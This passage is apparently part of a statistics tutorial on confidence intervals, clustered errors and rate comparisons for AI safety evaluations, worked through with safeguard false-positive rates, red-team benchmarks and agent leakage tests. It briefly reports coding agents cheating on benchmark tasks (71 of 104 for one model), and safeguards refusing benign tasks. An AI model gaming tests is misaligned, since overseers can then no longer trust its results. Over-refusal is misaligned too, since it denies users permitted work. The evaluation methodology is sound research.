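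Eypasch and colleagues call 3 ÷ n the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval, which obscures that it is one-sided. A two-sided interval normally allows a 2.5% risk of error at each end, so when there are no events its exact upper limit is about 3.7 ÷ n, and Wilson's is about 3.84 ÷ n. *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero*, a page in GraphPad's statistics software manual, explains that a two-sided 95% interval really gives 97.5% confidence when there are no events. The true rate can't be below the lower limit of zero, so only the upper limit can be wrong.

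Identical results can look different when one is reported with a one-sided limit and the other with a two-sided limit. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, tested a method for finding faults in a simulated system. On fault-free data, it raised a false alarm for none of 20 components, and they report a one-sided exact limit of 13.9%. For another check with the same 0 of 20 result, they report a two-sided limit of 16.8%. Both limits are correct and clearly labelled, but a reader who copied them into one column would think the false-alarm result was more precise.

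A one-sided limit suits a claim that researchers fixed beforehand. Zhu and Chang decided before the experiment that a rate of up to 20% was tolerable, and their limit of 13.9% is below that. They claim only that the false-alarm rate has this limit under the conditions they tested, and they explicitly don't claim that it is zero.

The rule of three is a poor choice for tables in which some systems have events and others don't. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the rule has no equally simple version for other counts, so people end up mixing methods. Suppose one safeguard has 0 false positives in 50 tasks and another has 1. If the table gives the rule-of-three limit for the first (6%) and the plain rate for the second (2%), the first looks three times worse even though it had fewer false positives. Their Wilson upper limits, 7.1% and 10.5%, put them in the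 right order.

Adding up upper limits also exaggerates the risk. If a company uses three safeguards, each with no false positives on a separate set of 50 tasks, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 6% for each, and these add up to 18%. But if each rate were 6%, the chance of 150 clean trials would be about 1 in 10,000. A one-sided 95% upper limit for the sum of the three rates is about 6%.

### How many clean trials does a claim need?

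Solving z² ÷ (n + z²) for n gives the number of clean trials that the Wilson interval requires for a chosen upper limit U:

n ≥ z² × (1 − U) ÷ U

The table compares this with the exact limits. The numbers assume that there are no events at all.

| Upper limit | Wilson, two-sided | Exact, two-sided | Exact, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73 | 72 | 59 |
| 1% | 381 | 368 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 3,838 | 3,688 | 2,995 |

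Reducing the limit by a factor of ten takes roughly ten times as many trials. With the Wilson interval, a 5% limit takes 73 trials if there are no false positives and 110 if there is one.

A small sample can be enough to support a modest claim. Luo and colleagues, who looked for coding agents that cheated on benchmark tasks, show 95% Wilson intervals in their charts. On SWEBench Pro, GPT-6 Astra cheated on none of the 96 tasks in its comparison, so the interval's upper limit is 3.8%. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on 71 of 104. The two models' test conditions may have differed, but sampling error can't explain that gap. Supporting a claim that GPT-6 Astra cheats on fewer than one task in a thousand would take about 40 times as many tasks.

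*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works out which claims a clean result, meaning no harmful responses, can support. One example is AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. If a model has a clean result on all 520, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its violation rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A model that responds harmfully to 1% of such requests would have a 0.5% chance of a clean result. The chance rises to 59% if the model's rate is 0.1%, and to 95% if it is 0.01%.

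Kaur also calculates how far such a result should change someone's mind. The calculation compares a riskier hypothesis, that the violation rate is p, with a safer one, that it is half as high. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the clean result under the riskier hypothesis divided by its probability under the safer one:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)]^n

The odds of the riskier hypothesis after the test equal its odds before the test multiplied by this ratio. Suppose someone considers rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely. After 520 clean trials, the ratio is 0.07, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the probability of the higher rate falls only to 44%.

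The evidential ceiling is the most that one result can change these odds, given the number of trials researchers can run. Even with 100,000 trials, a clean result can't halve the odds if the higher rate is below about 1 in 70,000. Kaur argues that for failures that rare, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the likelihood ratio has to fall to 0.01. That takes 915 clean trials when p is 1% and 9,204 when it is 0.1%.

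Kaur reasonably concludes that clean benchmark results are good evidence about common failures and weak evidence about rare ones. Kaur also claims that, with 520 trials and a rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one observed failure. As Kaur acknowledges, a single failure also favours the safer hypothesis here, because the riskier one predicts about five. The ratio therefore compares two favourable results, and doesn't show that good news outweighs bad news.

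The same arithmetic works for false positives. ReDiR's results on 50 clean tasks favour a true rate of 5% over 10% by about 15 to 1, but they favour 1% over 2% by only 1.7 to 1. These results are useful to a company that would reject a safeguard with a 10% false-positive rate, but they are very little help in determining whether the rate is 1% or 2%.

Readers can do these calculations only if they know the number of failures and the number of trials, because "0%" alone could mean 0 of 10 or 0 of 10,000. In a preliminary review of nine safety documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both numbers exactly.

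### What no interval covers

Confidence intervals reflect only sampling error, so they don't allow for wrong labels. If one of MAGE's three refusals on database tasks was justified, that trial shouldn't count as benign, and the rate falls from 3 of 10 (30%) to 2 of 9 (22%).

Unrepresentative cases are harder to deal with. Kaur argues that a clean result sets no limit on the failure rate in real use. Suppose a system fails only on one kind of request, which is almost absent from the benchmark but makes up most real traffic. The benchmark will almost certainly come out clean, and the deployed system will fail most of the time. To rule this out, researchers need a reason to think the test cases resemble the traffic.

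Kaur measured how closely prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another benchmark of harmful requests, resemble one another and real chatbot queries. On one measure of text similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 among themselves and 0.057 against 9,089 real queries. Kaur cautions that these were ordinary queries, so the benchmark prompts could still be close to what attackers send.

Ordinary queries are the right comparison for false positives. If the detector MTK had a false positive rate of 5% on 10,000 curated prompts, the Wilson interval would be 4.6% to 5.4%, far below the 23.6% that Tehabsim and colleagues measured on real prompts.

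Confidence intervals also don't account for choices researchers made after seeing the results. Dai and colleagues selected ReDiR's settings by comparing several variants on harmful and benign tasks. The variants they chose had no false positives, while one they rejected had wrongly refused 2 of the 40 benign tasks. The numbers of file, database and terminal tasks match those in the main table, so they may have chosen and tested the settings on the same tasks. If so, ReDiR's false positive rate could be somewhat higher on new tasks, and its upper limit of 7.1% doesn't allow for that.

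Biased scoring becomes more misleading as the number of trials grows. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 3% of correct runs as false positives, and the safeguard never makes a mistake. With ten trials, the judge will usually mark none, and the interval will include the true rate of zero. With 1,000 trials, it will mark about 30, giving an interval of 2.1% to 4.3%. Unless researchers correct for the judge's errors, the larger test gives a much narrower interval that excludes the true rate.

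## How many independent trials does a benchmark contain?

The Wilson interval assumes independent trials, but many benchmarks run each task several times. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) describes a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. Each institute wrote six routine tasks in which an agent could leak sensitive information, then ran all twelve tasks ten times with each of three models. In Singapore's runs of its own six tasks, one model, Model B, met every safety criterion every time. The paper gives no confidence intervals. The table shows how much the Wilson upper limit depends on what counts as a trial.

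| Unit | Violations | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| One safety criterion in one run | 0 of 290 | 1.3% |
| One run | 0 of 60 | 6.0% |
| One task | 0 of 6 | 39.0% |

The 290 verdicts come from 60 runs of the same six tasks. On the six Korean tasks, again in Singapore's runs, Model B broke at least one safety criterion in 22 of the 55 runs that finished (40%). Those tasks involve different work, so they aren't a second sample from the same collection. Still, anyone who had taken 6% as the upper limit for routine tasks in general would have expected at most three or four runs with a violation.

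An agent that fails a task once will probably fail it again, so repeated runs of the same task tend to agree. In one Singaporean task, a pushy customer asks for supplier details that the agent must not share. Model A broke a safety criterion in all ten of Singapore's runs of this task, and in 29 of its 60 runs overall. If every run had independently had the same 48% chance of a violation, all ten runs of a given task would contain violations in about one of every 1,400 sets of ten.

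### The design effect

Statisticians measure this agreement with the intraclass correlation, written ρ (rho). *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) defines it for agents as the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between tasks:

ρ = variance between tasks ÷ (variance between tasks + variance within tasks)

If the correlation ρ between runs of the same task is 1, every run has the same result, and repeating the task adds no information. If ρ is 0, every task has the same violation rate, and another run adds as much information as a new task. For values in between, after one run of a task produces a violation, the next run has a probability of p + (1 − p)ρ of producing another, where p is the average violation rate. If p is 5% and ρ is 0.5, that probability is 52.5%.

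The correlation determines how much information the repeated runs add. Suppose each task has m runs and each result has variance σ². The variance of a task's total is the sum of its m variances and the m(m − 1) covariances between different runs, each equal to ρσ²:

variance of the total = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Independent runs would give mσ², so the part in brackets is the factor by which correlation inflates the variance. It is called the design effect, and dividing by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would carry as much information:

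effective sample size = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 10 tasks, 5 runs of each and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 50 runs are equivalent to about 17 independent trials. If none of the runs has a violation, the Wilson upper limit is 3.841 ÷ (16.7 + 3.841), or 18.7%, compared with 7.1% for 50 independent trials. The table gives the same calculation for other correlations.

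| Correlation | Design effect | Effective sample size | Upper limit for 0 in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 7.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 35.7 | 9.7% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 16.7 | 18.7% |
| 0.8 | 4.2 | 11.9 | 24.4% |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 27.8% |

Kaur calls putting an effective sample size into a binomial formula a first-order heuristic, and prefers a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own violation rate from a Beta distribution. With a correlation of 0.5, that model gives an exact two-sided limit of 15.3% for the example, compared with 19.9% from the exact binomial method with 16.7 effective trials. The heuristic is somewhat too cautious here, but ignoring the correlation is much too optimistic.

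If no run has a violation, the variance between tasks and the variance within tasks are both zero, so the formula for ρ becomes zero divided by zero. The results therefore can't show which row of the table applies. Without other evidence about ρ, the cautious choice is to count tasks and report 0 of 10, with an upper limit of 27.8%.

Counting tasks rather than runs is too strict if nobody wants to generalise beyond those tasks. If an agent will only ever do these ten tasks, in equal proportions, the 50 runs do support an upper limit of about 7% on its average violation rate. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites work by Abadie and colleagues on this point. Whether an analysis needs to allow for groups depends on how researchers sampled the cases and assigned the treatments, not only on whether results within a group are correlated. Most benchmark users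 do want to generalise, because their own tasks differ from the benchmark's.

### Seeds, paraphrases and generated cases

Running a prompt with five random seeds still tests only one prompt. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), who studied how consistently jailbreaks succeed, ran 1,000 prompts with five seeds each and counted these as 5,000 trials in the Wilson formula. At an observed rate of 50%, this gives a margin of error of ±1.4 percentage points, compared with ±3.1 if each prompt counts as one trial. They also mention a ten-prompt evaluation set, for which both margins would be far wider.

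Mixing prompts and responses in the same calculation can distort the rate. Kaur discusses a developer's disclosure of 4 failures among 328 prompts (1.2%), with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. The developer had sampled five responses per prompt and scored all 1,640. Dividing the 4 failed prompts by the 1,640 responses would give 0.24%, which is neither the share of prompts that failed nor the share of responses that were harmful.

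Paraphrases of a prompt also need to be grouped with it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) puts each prompt, its paraphrases and every response to them in a single group. In one set of tests, this reduces 195 prompt identifiers to 75 groups. For one of the measurements, treating each row of data as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

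Even a weak correlation matters when groups are large. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. If that applied to AdvBench's 520 prompts, they would be equivalent to about 153 independent trials. For a model with no failures, the one-sided upper limit on the failure rate would then rise from 0.57% to about 1.9%.

Software can generate almost any number of test cases, so the nominal sample size may mean very little. Metere (2026), in *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes*, tested a gate that screens an agent's messages. The gate flagged none of the 10,000 harmless messages in each category, which gives a Wilson upper limit of 0.0384% on the false-positive rate. But the messages came from templates with hundreds of variants per category. If a category had 500 variants, and the gate treated all copies of a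 variant alike, the limit would be 0.76%, and it would apply only to messages built from these templates. Metere describes the result as covering the gate's own classifier surface (the patterns it was built to recognise) and "not a generalisation claim". A separate test used messages written by language models.

Outputs from one session can also affect each other directly. Metere tested another version of the gate with a monitor for unusual activity, and it flagged between 8,472 and 10,000 of the 10,000 harmless messages in each category. The test software sent about 250 messages per second, and the monitor flags any sender that exceeds 60 per minute. The pace of the test caused the false positives, so 10,000 messages amounted to one observation of the monitor under unrealistic load.

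### Analysing grouped results

The simplest remedy is to reduce each task to one result. Suppose a benchmark runs ten tasks five times each. One task has violations in all five runs, another has one violation, and the other eight have none. The overall rate is 6 of 50, or 12%, and treating the runs as independent gives a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. Calculating each task's violation rate (100%, 20% and eight zeros) and dividing the standard deviation of these ten numbers by √10 gives a standard error of 10.0 points instead. The violation rate is still 12%, but the variance of the estimate is 4.7 times as large. This ratio is the design effect, and dividing the 50 runs by it gives an effective sample size of 10.6. The Wilson interval for that sample size is 2.5% to 41.7%, compared with 5.6% to 23.8% for 50 independent runs.

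Averaging a task's runs is usually better than counting the task as failed if any run fails. The second method would give 2 of 10, which is a valid rate, but it measures how often a task fails at least once across several runs, as when an attacker gets several attempts.

More runs per task make each task's average more precise but don't reduce the differences between tasks. With k tasks, the variance of the overall rate is

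variance = (variance between tasks) ÷ k + (variance within tasks) ÷ (k × m)

Increasing m shrinks only the second part. Extra runs are still useful for finding out whether an agent is consistent.

Clustered standard errors extend this approach to groups of different sizes. For each group, the researcher adds up the differences between its results and the overall average, then squares the total. The standard error is found by summing these squares, taking the square root, and dividing by the number of trials. Differences in the same direction add up before they are squared, so correlation within groups increases the standard error. In the example, the standard error is 9.5 points, or 10.0 with a common correction for having only ten groups.

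The usual starting point for applying this method to language models is Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which recommends clustered standard errors when, for example, several questions share a passage. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such analyses, clustered errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. A factor of three means a design effect of nine, so 900 answers would provide about as much information as 100 independent ones.

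Clustered standard errors are too small when there are few groups. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum. It reports that with 11 to 20 groups, tests that should find a spurious difference only 5% of the time find one 8% to 12% of the time. Many agent benchmarks have fewer than 50 tasks, so their clustered intervals need a correction for small samples.

A group-level bootstrap resamples whole groups, such as all the runs of one task. If a benchmark has ten tasks, the computer draws ten at random, with repeats allowed, and calculates the rate over all their runs. It does this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the rates as the 95% confidence interval.

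Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, used this method for a detector that looks for copied text in an email agent's replies. The detector flagged 70 of 192 harmless replies (36.5%). The replies came from 24 request templates with eight source records each. Resampling the templates gave an interval of 21.9% to 51.6%, while a plain Wilson interval would be 30.0% to 43.5%. The difference in width implies a design effect of almost five, so the 192 replies provided about as much information as 40 independent ones.

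Part of that correlation reflects the kinds of request in the test. The detector flagged 68 of the 96 replies that quoted a record or reused it as a template, but only 2 of the 96 others. Xiao acknowledges that his resampling lets the mix of requests vary. Drawing six templates of each kind in every resample would keep the mix fixed and probably narrow the interval. Xiao also notes that the intervals don't account for who wrote the templates or which attack mechanism was chosen, so templates written by someone else could produce rates outside them.

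Like the ordinary bootstrap, the group-level version gives a zero-width interval when there are no violations. It also underestimates the uncertainty when there are only a few groups.

Hierarchical models estimate the differences between groups explicitly. The beta-binomial is a simple example. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses models of this type to analyse a fixed system with few runs per task, and also treats prompt templates as groups to estimate how much performance depends on the wording. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits a model with several levels to 29,923 results from only 1,117 tasks in nine benchmarks. The model separates differences between tasks from differences between benchmarks. It also uses partial pooling, which moves estimates based on few results towards the average of similar ones.

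These models make good use of sparse data, but they depend on assumptions about how violation rates vary between tasks. When no violations are observed, those assumptions largely determine the upper limit, so researchers should show how it changes under other plausible assumptions.

### More sources or more problems?

Researchers can also prevent much of the problem when they choose the test cases. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much precision a benchmark loses when its problems come from fewer sources. One experiment used GSM-Symbolic, which creates variants of school maths problems from templates. It varied the number of templates but kept every test at 100 problems. The table shows how much the score varied between repeated draws of the problems, and how often two kinds of nominal 95% interval contained the score for the whole collection.

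| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of score | Coverage, ordinary interval | Coverage, group bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval stayed about 13.5 points wide throughout, even though the score had become less reliable. The correlation within templates was about 0.74. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74, or 7.7, so the 100 problems give about as much precision as 13 independent ones. Increasing the number of problems per template from five to ten would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%. A team that needs more precision should therefore write more templates.

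The source of a task matters much less in SWE-bench Verified, which takes its coding tasks from 12 software repositories. The correlation within a repository was only 0.037, but 40 tasks from two repositories still gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. In these tests, the group bootstrap's confidence intervals contained the true value only 53% of the time with two repositories. With one repository the figure was 0%, because resampling a single repository always returns the same tasks.

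Qiu estimates the correlation from other data, such as earlier systems' results on the same benchmark, and multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated tests. For the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, coverage was only 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten. The method may therefore be less reliable for safety benchmarks that count an attack as successful if any of many attempts works.

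The same approach could help when a model never breaks a safety rule. If earlier models broke the rule on some of the same tasks, their results give a rough correlation to use for that model. But Qiu found that the correlation on SWE-bench varied about tenfold between systems, from 0.007 to 0.073, and both benchmarks measure ability rather than safety. A correlation from earlier models is therefore better used as one scenario alongside the cautious count of tasks than in place of it.

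## How can two rates be tested against each other?

In tests by Dai and colleagues, the safeguard MAGE wrongly refused 5 of 50 benign tasks, and their own safeguard, ReDiR, refused none. The Wilson intervals for these rates are 4.3% to 21.4% for MAGE and 0% to 7.1% for ReDiR. Since the intervals overlap, a reader might conclude that the two safeguards could easily have the same true rate, perhaps 6%.

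A shared false positive rate of 6% fits each result separately but not both together. If errors are independent, MAGE would have five or more false positives in 18% of such tests at that rate, and ReDiR would have none in 4.5%. Both would happen in less than 1% of tests.

Requiring that two confidence intervals don't overlap is too strict a test of whether the rates differ, because it adds up the full uncertainty of both rates. Suppose two rates come from separate samples and have the same standard error s. Their 95% intervals stop overlapping when the rates are 2 × 1.96s, or 3.92s, apart. But the standard error of the difference is only √2 × s, because the variances add, so a gap of 2.77s is already significant at the 5% level. Intervals that don't overlap are therefore strong evidence of a difference, but overlap is only weak evidence that the rates are the same.

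Some readers check whether one system's rate falls inside the other's interval. This is too lenient a test for a difference, because the rates of two equally good systems would fail it by chance about 17% of the time, with one falling outside the other's interval. Researchers need an interval for the difference between two rates to find out how far apart they are.

### Newcombe's interval

In 1998, Robert Newcombe published an interval for the difference between two rates from separate samples. It reuses their Wilson limits. With p₁ and p₂ for the observed rates, l for a lower Wilson limit and u for an upper one:

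lower limit = (p₁ − p₂) − √[(p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²]

upper limit = (p₁ − p₂) + √[(u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²]

The true gap is smallest if the first rate is really lower than observed and the second is really higher, so the lower limit uses those two distances. The upper limit uses the other two. For MAGE and ReDiR, in percentage points:

1. lower limit = 10.0 − √(5.65² + 7.14²) = 10.0 − 9.1 = 0.9
2. upper limit = 10.0 + √(11.36² + 0²) = 21.4

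MAGE's false-positive rate is therefore about 1 to 21 percentage points higher than ReDiR's. The Wald interval of 1.7 to 18.3 points would be too narrow because it again treats ReDiR's rate of zero as certain.

Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that the Wald interval also performs poorly for differences between rates when tests are small. They say Newcombe's interval is better but harder to implement, and recommend a Bayesian comparison instead. That objection seems weak, because Newcombe's interval needs only four Wilson limits and a square root. The Bayesian method has the advantage of giving the probability that one rate is higher than the other. With uniform priors and separate samples, the probability that MAGE's rate is higher than ReDiR's is 98.7%.

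### McNemar's test for shared cases

MAGE and ReDiR ran on the same 50 tasks, so their results can also be compared task by task.

| | ReDiR refused | ReDiR didn't refuse |
|---|---|---|
| MAGE refused | 0 | 5 |
| MAGE didn't refuse | 0 | 45 |

On 45 tasks the safeguards agreed, and those tasks give no information about which of them refuses more often. The test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947 therefore uses only the disagreements. If the two true rates are equal, a disagreement is as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. With b cases that only the first system flagged and c that only the second flagged, the exact two-sided p-value is

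p = 2 × the probability of at most min(b, c) heads in b + c tosses

Here b is 5 and c is 0, so p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

The number of agreements doesn't affect p, but it does affect the difference between the rates, which is (b − c) ÷ n, where b and c count the disagreements in each direction and n is the number of tasks. Five disagreements, all in the same direction, give the same p-value with 50 tasks as with 5,000, but the difference is 10 points with 50 tasks and 0.1 points with 5,000. A table should therefore give the difference alongside the p-value.

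Readers usually can't work out b and c, the two counts of disagreements, from two published rates. Suppose detector A flags 12 of 100 benign cases and detector B flags 6. If A also flagged all six of B's cases, there are six disagreements, all flagged only by A, and p is 0.03. If they flagged entirely different cases, the disagreements split 12 to 6 and p is 0.24. Researchers who release the result for each case let others run this test.

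### Why the methods disagree about 5 against 0

Newcombe's interval excludes zero, which suggests a significant difference, but McNemar's exact test gives a p-value above 0.05. Other methods show that the different treatment of shared cases isn't the main reason for this disagreement.

| Method | Assumes | Result for 5 against 0 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Newcombe's 95% interval | Separate samples | 0.9 to 21.4 points |
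| Fisher's exact test | Separate samples | p = 0.056 |
| McNemar's exact test | Shared cases | p = 0.0625 |
| McNemar's test with mid-p | Shared cases | p = 0.031 |
| McNemar's test with a bell-curve approximation | Shared cases | p = 0.025 |

Both exact tests give p-values just above 0.05, while the approximate methods give p-values below it. An exact test guarantees that systems with equal rates will be found significantly different at most 5% of the time. With so few events, only a few p-values are possible, so the test has to be stricter than 5% to keep that guarantee. With five disagreements, the lowest possible p-value in McNemar's exact test is 0.0625, so no result could have been significant. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed outcome, which makes it less strict but no longer guarantees the 5% limit.

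Bowyer and colleagues cite a 1969 result by Altham that shows how cautious Fisher's test is. The test is equivalent to a Bayesian analysis with the most extreme priors, in which one system always succeeds and the other always fails. For this example, the priors would be that MAGE refuses nothing and ReDiR refuses everything. The probability that MAGE's rate is higher would still be 97.2%, compared with 98.7% under uniform priors.

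The methods therefore show evidence of similar strength, but their results fall on different sides of an arbitrary threshold. MAGE probably refuses more benign tasks than ReDiR, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. Researchers should choose the method before they see the results, so that they can't pick whichever one gives the answer they prefer.

Dai and colleagues don't state how many times they ran each task, or which of their three models the safeguards protected. Their percentages are consistent with one result per task, which McNemar's test requires. If they ran each task more than once, a better analysis would average each task's results first and then use the variation among the 50 per-task differences.

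### When the overlap doesn't matter

In a larger test, the evidence can be strong enough that the choice of method does not affect the conclusion. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) tests a filter of the same name that screens prompts before they reach a language model. The benign test cases were 238 legal and compliance questions in Chinese, such as whether posting radical slogans abroad is a crime under a particular article. A simple classifier based on word frequencies wrongly flagged 14 (5.9%), and COGNIT-Guard flagged 1 (0.4%).

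The Wilson intervals, 3.5% to 9.6% and 0.1% to 2.3%, don't overlap. Newcombe's interval for the difference is 2.4 to 9.2 points. Chen tests the difference with Fisher's exact test, which gives p = 0.0008 but ignores the fact that both systems saw the same questions. The paper doesn't report whether COGNIT-Guard's one false positive was also among the classifier's 14. There are only two possibilities:

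- If it was, the disagreements are 13 to 0 and McNemar's exact p is 0.0002.
- If it wasn't, they are 14 to 1 and p is 0.001.

When two models are tested on the same cases, the gap between their rates can be too small to be significant, however their results overlap. In Beno's tests of safeguards for coding agents, two models interrupted 15 and 12 of the same 252 clean actions. The evidence for a difference would be strongest if the first model interrupted all 12 of the actions that the second did, plus three more. Even then, p would be 0.25.

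Chen uses McNemar's test to compare accuracy over all 607 cases, harmful and benign. COGNIT-Guard got 600 right and the classifier got 579. The reported test statistic implies that the systems differed on 27 cases, with COGNIT-Guard right on 24 and the classifier right on 3. The other 580 cases did not affect the result.

These p-values assume that the questions are independent. Chen removed exact duplicates, but close paraphrases could remain. If related questions produced a design effect of 3, the results would be about as informative as 5 false positives against 0 in a test a third as large, and the conclusion would again depend on the method. The paper doesn't report repeat runs, but these matter less here than for an agent, because both systems classify a prompt in a single step and would probably return the same verdict again.

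### How many cases does a comparison need?

The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a difference of a given size. If all the disagreements fall on one side, McNemar's exact test gives a significant result only when there are at least six. Suppose MAGE's true false-positive rate is 10% and ReDiR's is zero. With 50 tasks, MAGE would have only a 38% chance of making six or more refusals. Reaching 80% power, a common target, would take 78 tasks.

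A small test can also exaggerate the differences it finds. If ReDiR refuses none of 50 tasks, MAGE must refuse at least six, or 12%, for the difference to be significant. If researchers published only significant results, every published estimate of this 10-point gap would be too high.

Detecting smaller gaps takes far more cases. To detect the difference between false-positive rates of 2% and 1% with 80% power, researchers need about 2,300 benign cases per system if they use separate samples. Testing both systems on the same cases reduces this number only if the systems tend to make mistakes on the same ones. If the better system's false positives are all among the worse system's, about 800 shared cases are enough. If their errors are unrelated, researchers still need about 2,300 shared cases, which is half the total they would have to write for separate samples.

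### Many comparisons and uncertain ranks

A table with k systems allows k(k − 1) ÷ 2 pairwise comparisons, or 105 for the fifteen detectors in Liu's tests. If all fifteen were equally good, a test with exactly a 5% error rate would still produce about five significant differences.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cut-off by the number of comparisons. Holm's method is less strict and gives the same protection. It sorts m p-values from lowest to highest and compares the first with 0.05 ÷ m, the second with 0.05 ÷ (m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its cut-off. Chen's result of 14 against 1 would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for up to 51 comparisons, even with the less favourable overlap.

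By contrast, the table from Dai and colleagues has four systems (including an agent with no safeguard) and four types of task, which allow 24 pairwise comparisons within task types. After a Bonferroni correction, a group of ten tasks could give a significant result only if one system refused all ten and the other refused none. MAGE's 30% on database tasks stands out most in the table, but with three disagreements to none, it has a p-value of 0.25 even before correction. Researchers can avoid this problem by naming one main comparison in advance, such as the pooled rate for two particular safeguards.

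Sorting a table by rate ranks systems even when their true rates are equal. Suppose ten detectors all have a true false-positive rate of 5%, and researchers test each on 100 benign cases. If the detectors' errors are independent, the best one will typically score about 2% and the worst about 8%, a fourfold difference due entirely to chance.

Pairwise tests can also show how uncertain a rank is. A system's best plausible rank is one plus the number of systems that are significantly better, after correcting for multiple comparisons. Its worst plausible rank is the total number of systems minus the number that are significantly worse. On the pooled 50 tasks, no differences between the four systems are significant under McNemar's exact test, so each could rank anywhere from first to fourth, even MAGE, which had all five false positives. Another method is to resample the shared cases many times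 and record how often each system comes first. This works poorly when several systems have no errors, because they stay tied in every resample.

### Showing that two rates are close

ToolShield, the third safeguard in the tests by Dai and colleagues, also refused none of the 50 benign tasks. Its results all matched ReDiR's, so McNemar's test gives p = 1. This doesn't show that the two have the same false-positive rate, because Newcombe's interval for the difference is −7.1 to 7.1 percentage points. One could still wrongly refuse several more tasks per hundred than the other.

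To show that two rates are close enough, researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would accept given its consequences. On a million benign requests, for example, a margin of half a percentage point allows up to 5,000 extra false alarms. Researchers then usually run two one-sided tests, one for each direction. At the 5% level, this is equivalent to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.

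For ToolShield and ReDiR, the 90% interval is −5.1 to 5.1 points, so 50 clean tasks aren't quite enough to establish equivalence even within five points. If neither system had any false positives, establishing equivalence within two points would require 133 tasks, and within one point, 268. Gringras's comparison of harnesses used this approach with a two-point margin.

A company replacing one safeguard with another may only need to know that the new one isn't much worse, which it can check with a non-inferiority test.

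A difference can be statistically significant but negligible. If two detectors have false-positive rates of 1.0% and 1.2% on separate samples of 100,000 benign cases, the 95% interval for the gap is about 0.1 to 0.3 points. The interval excludes zero, but the gap is negligible if differences smaller than half a point don't matter.

### Rates from different benchmarks

Newcombe's formula can be applied to rates from two different benchmarks, but the resulting interval covers only sampling error. Chen's results show how badly such a comparison can go wrong. COGNIT-Guard and the simple classifier also ran on 1,406 safe questions from SafetyBench-ZH, a general safety benchmark in Chinese. The table uses a version of COGNIT-Guard trained with extra general safety examples. This version also had one false positive on the legal questions.

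| | Legal and compliance questions (238) | SafetyBench-ZH (1,406) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier | 5.9% | 38.0% |
| COGNIT-Guard | 0.4% | 19.8% |

COGNIT-Guard has a lower false-positive rate than the classifier on both benchmarks. Suppose, though, that one paper had reported only the classifier's 5.9% on the legal questions, and another only COGNIT-Guard's 19.8% on SafetyBench-ZH. Newcombe's interval for the difference would be 9.7 to 17.2 points in the classifier's favour. The difference would be highly significant but would favour the wrong system. The test shows that the two underlying rates differ, but it can't separate the effect of the system from the effect of the benchmark.

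A common reference system can sometimes help compare systems tested on different benchmarks. If researchers have run system A on one benchmark, system B on another and reference system R on both, they can divide each system's rate by R's rate on the same benchmark. In this made-up example, each rate comes from 500 cases.

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference R | 40 (8%) | 90 (18%) |
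| System A | 20 (4%) | not tested |
| System B | not tested | 30 (6%) |

A has the lower rate, but benchmark 2 is harder for R. A's rate is half of R's, while B's is a third of R's, which suggests that A would have about 1.5 times B's rate on the same cases. This estimate has the sampling error of four rates instead of two. If all four are treated as separate samples, the 95% interval for the ratio is 0.78 to 2.9, so the data don't show which system is better.

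The calculation assumes that a system's rate relative to R would be the same on both benchmarks. It also depends on whether that relative rate is measured as a gap in points or as a ratio. A is 4 points below R and B is 12 points below, but a system's gap and ratio can't both stay constant when R's rate changes from 8% to 18%.

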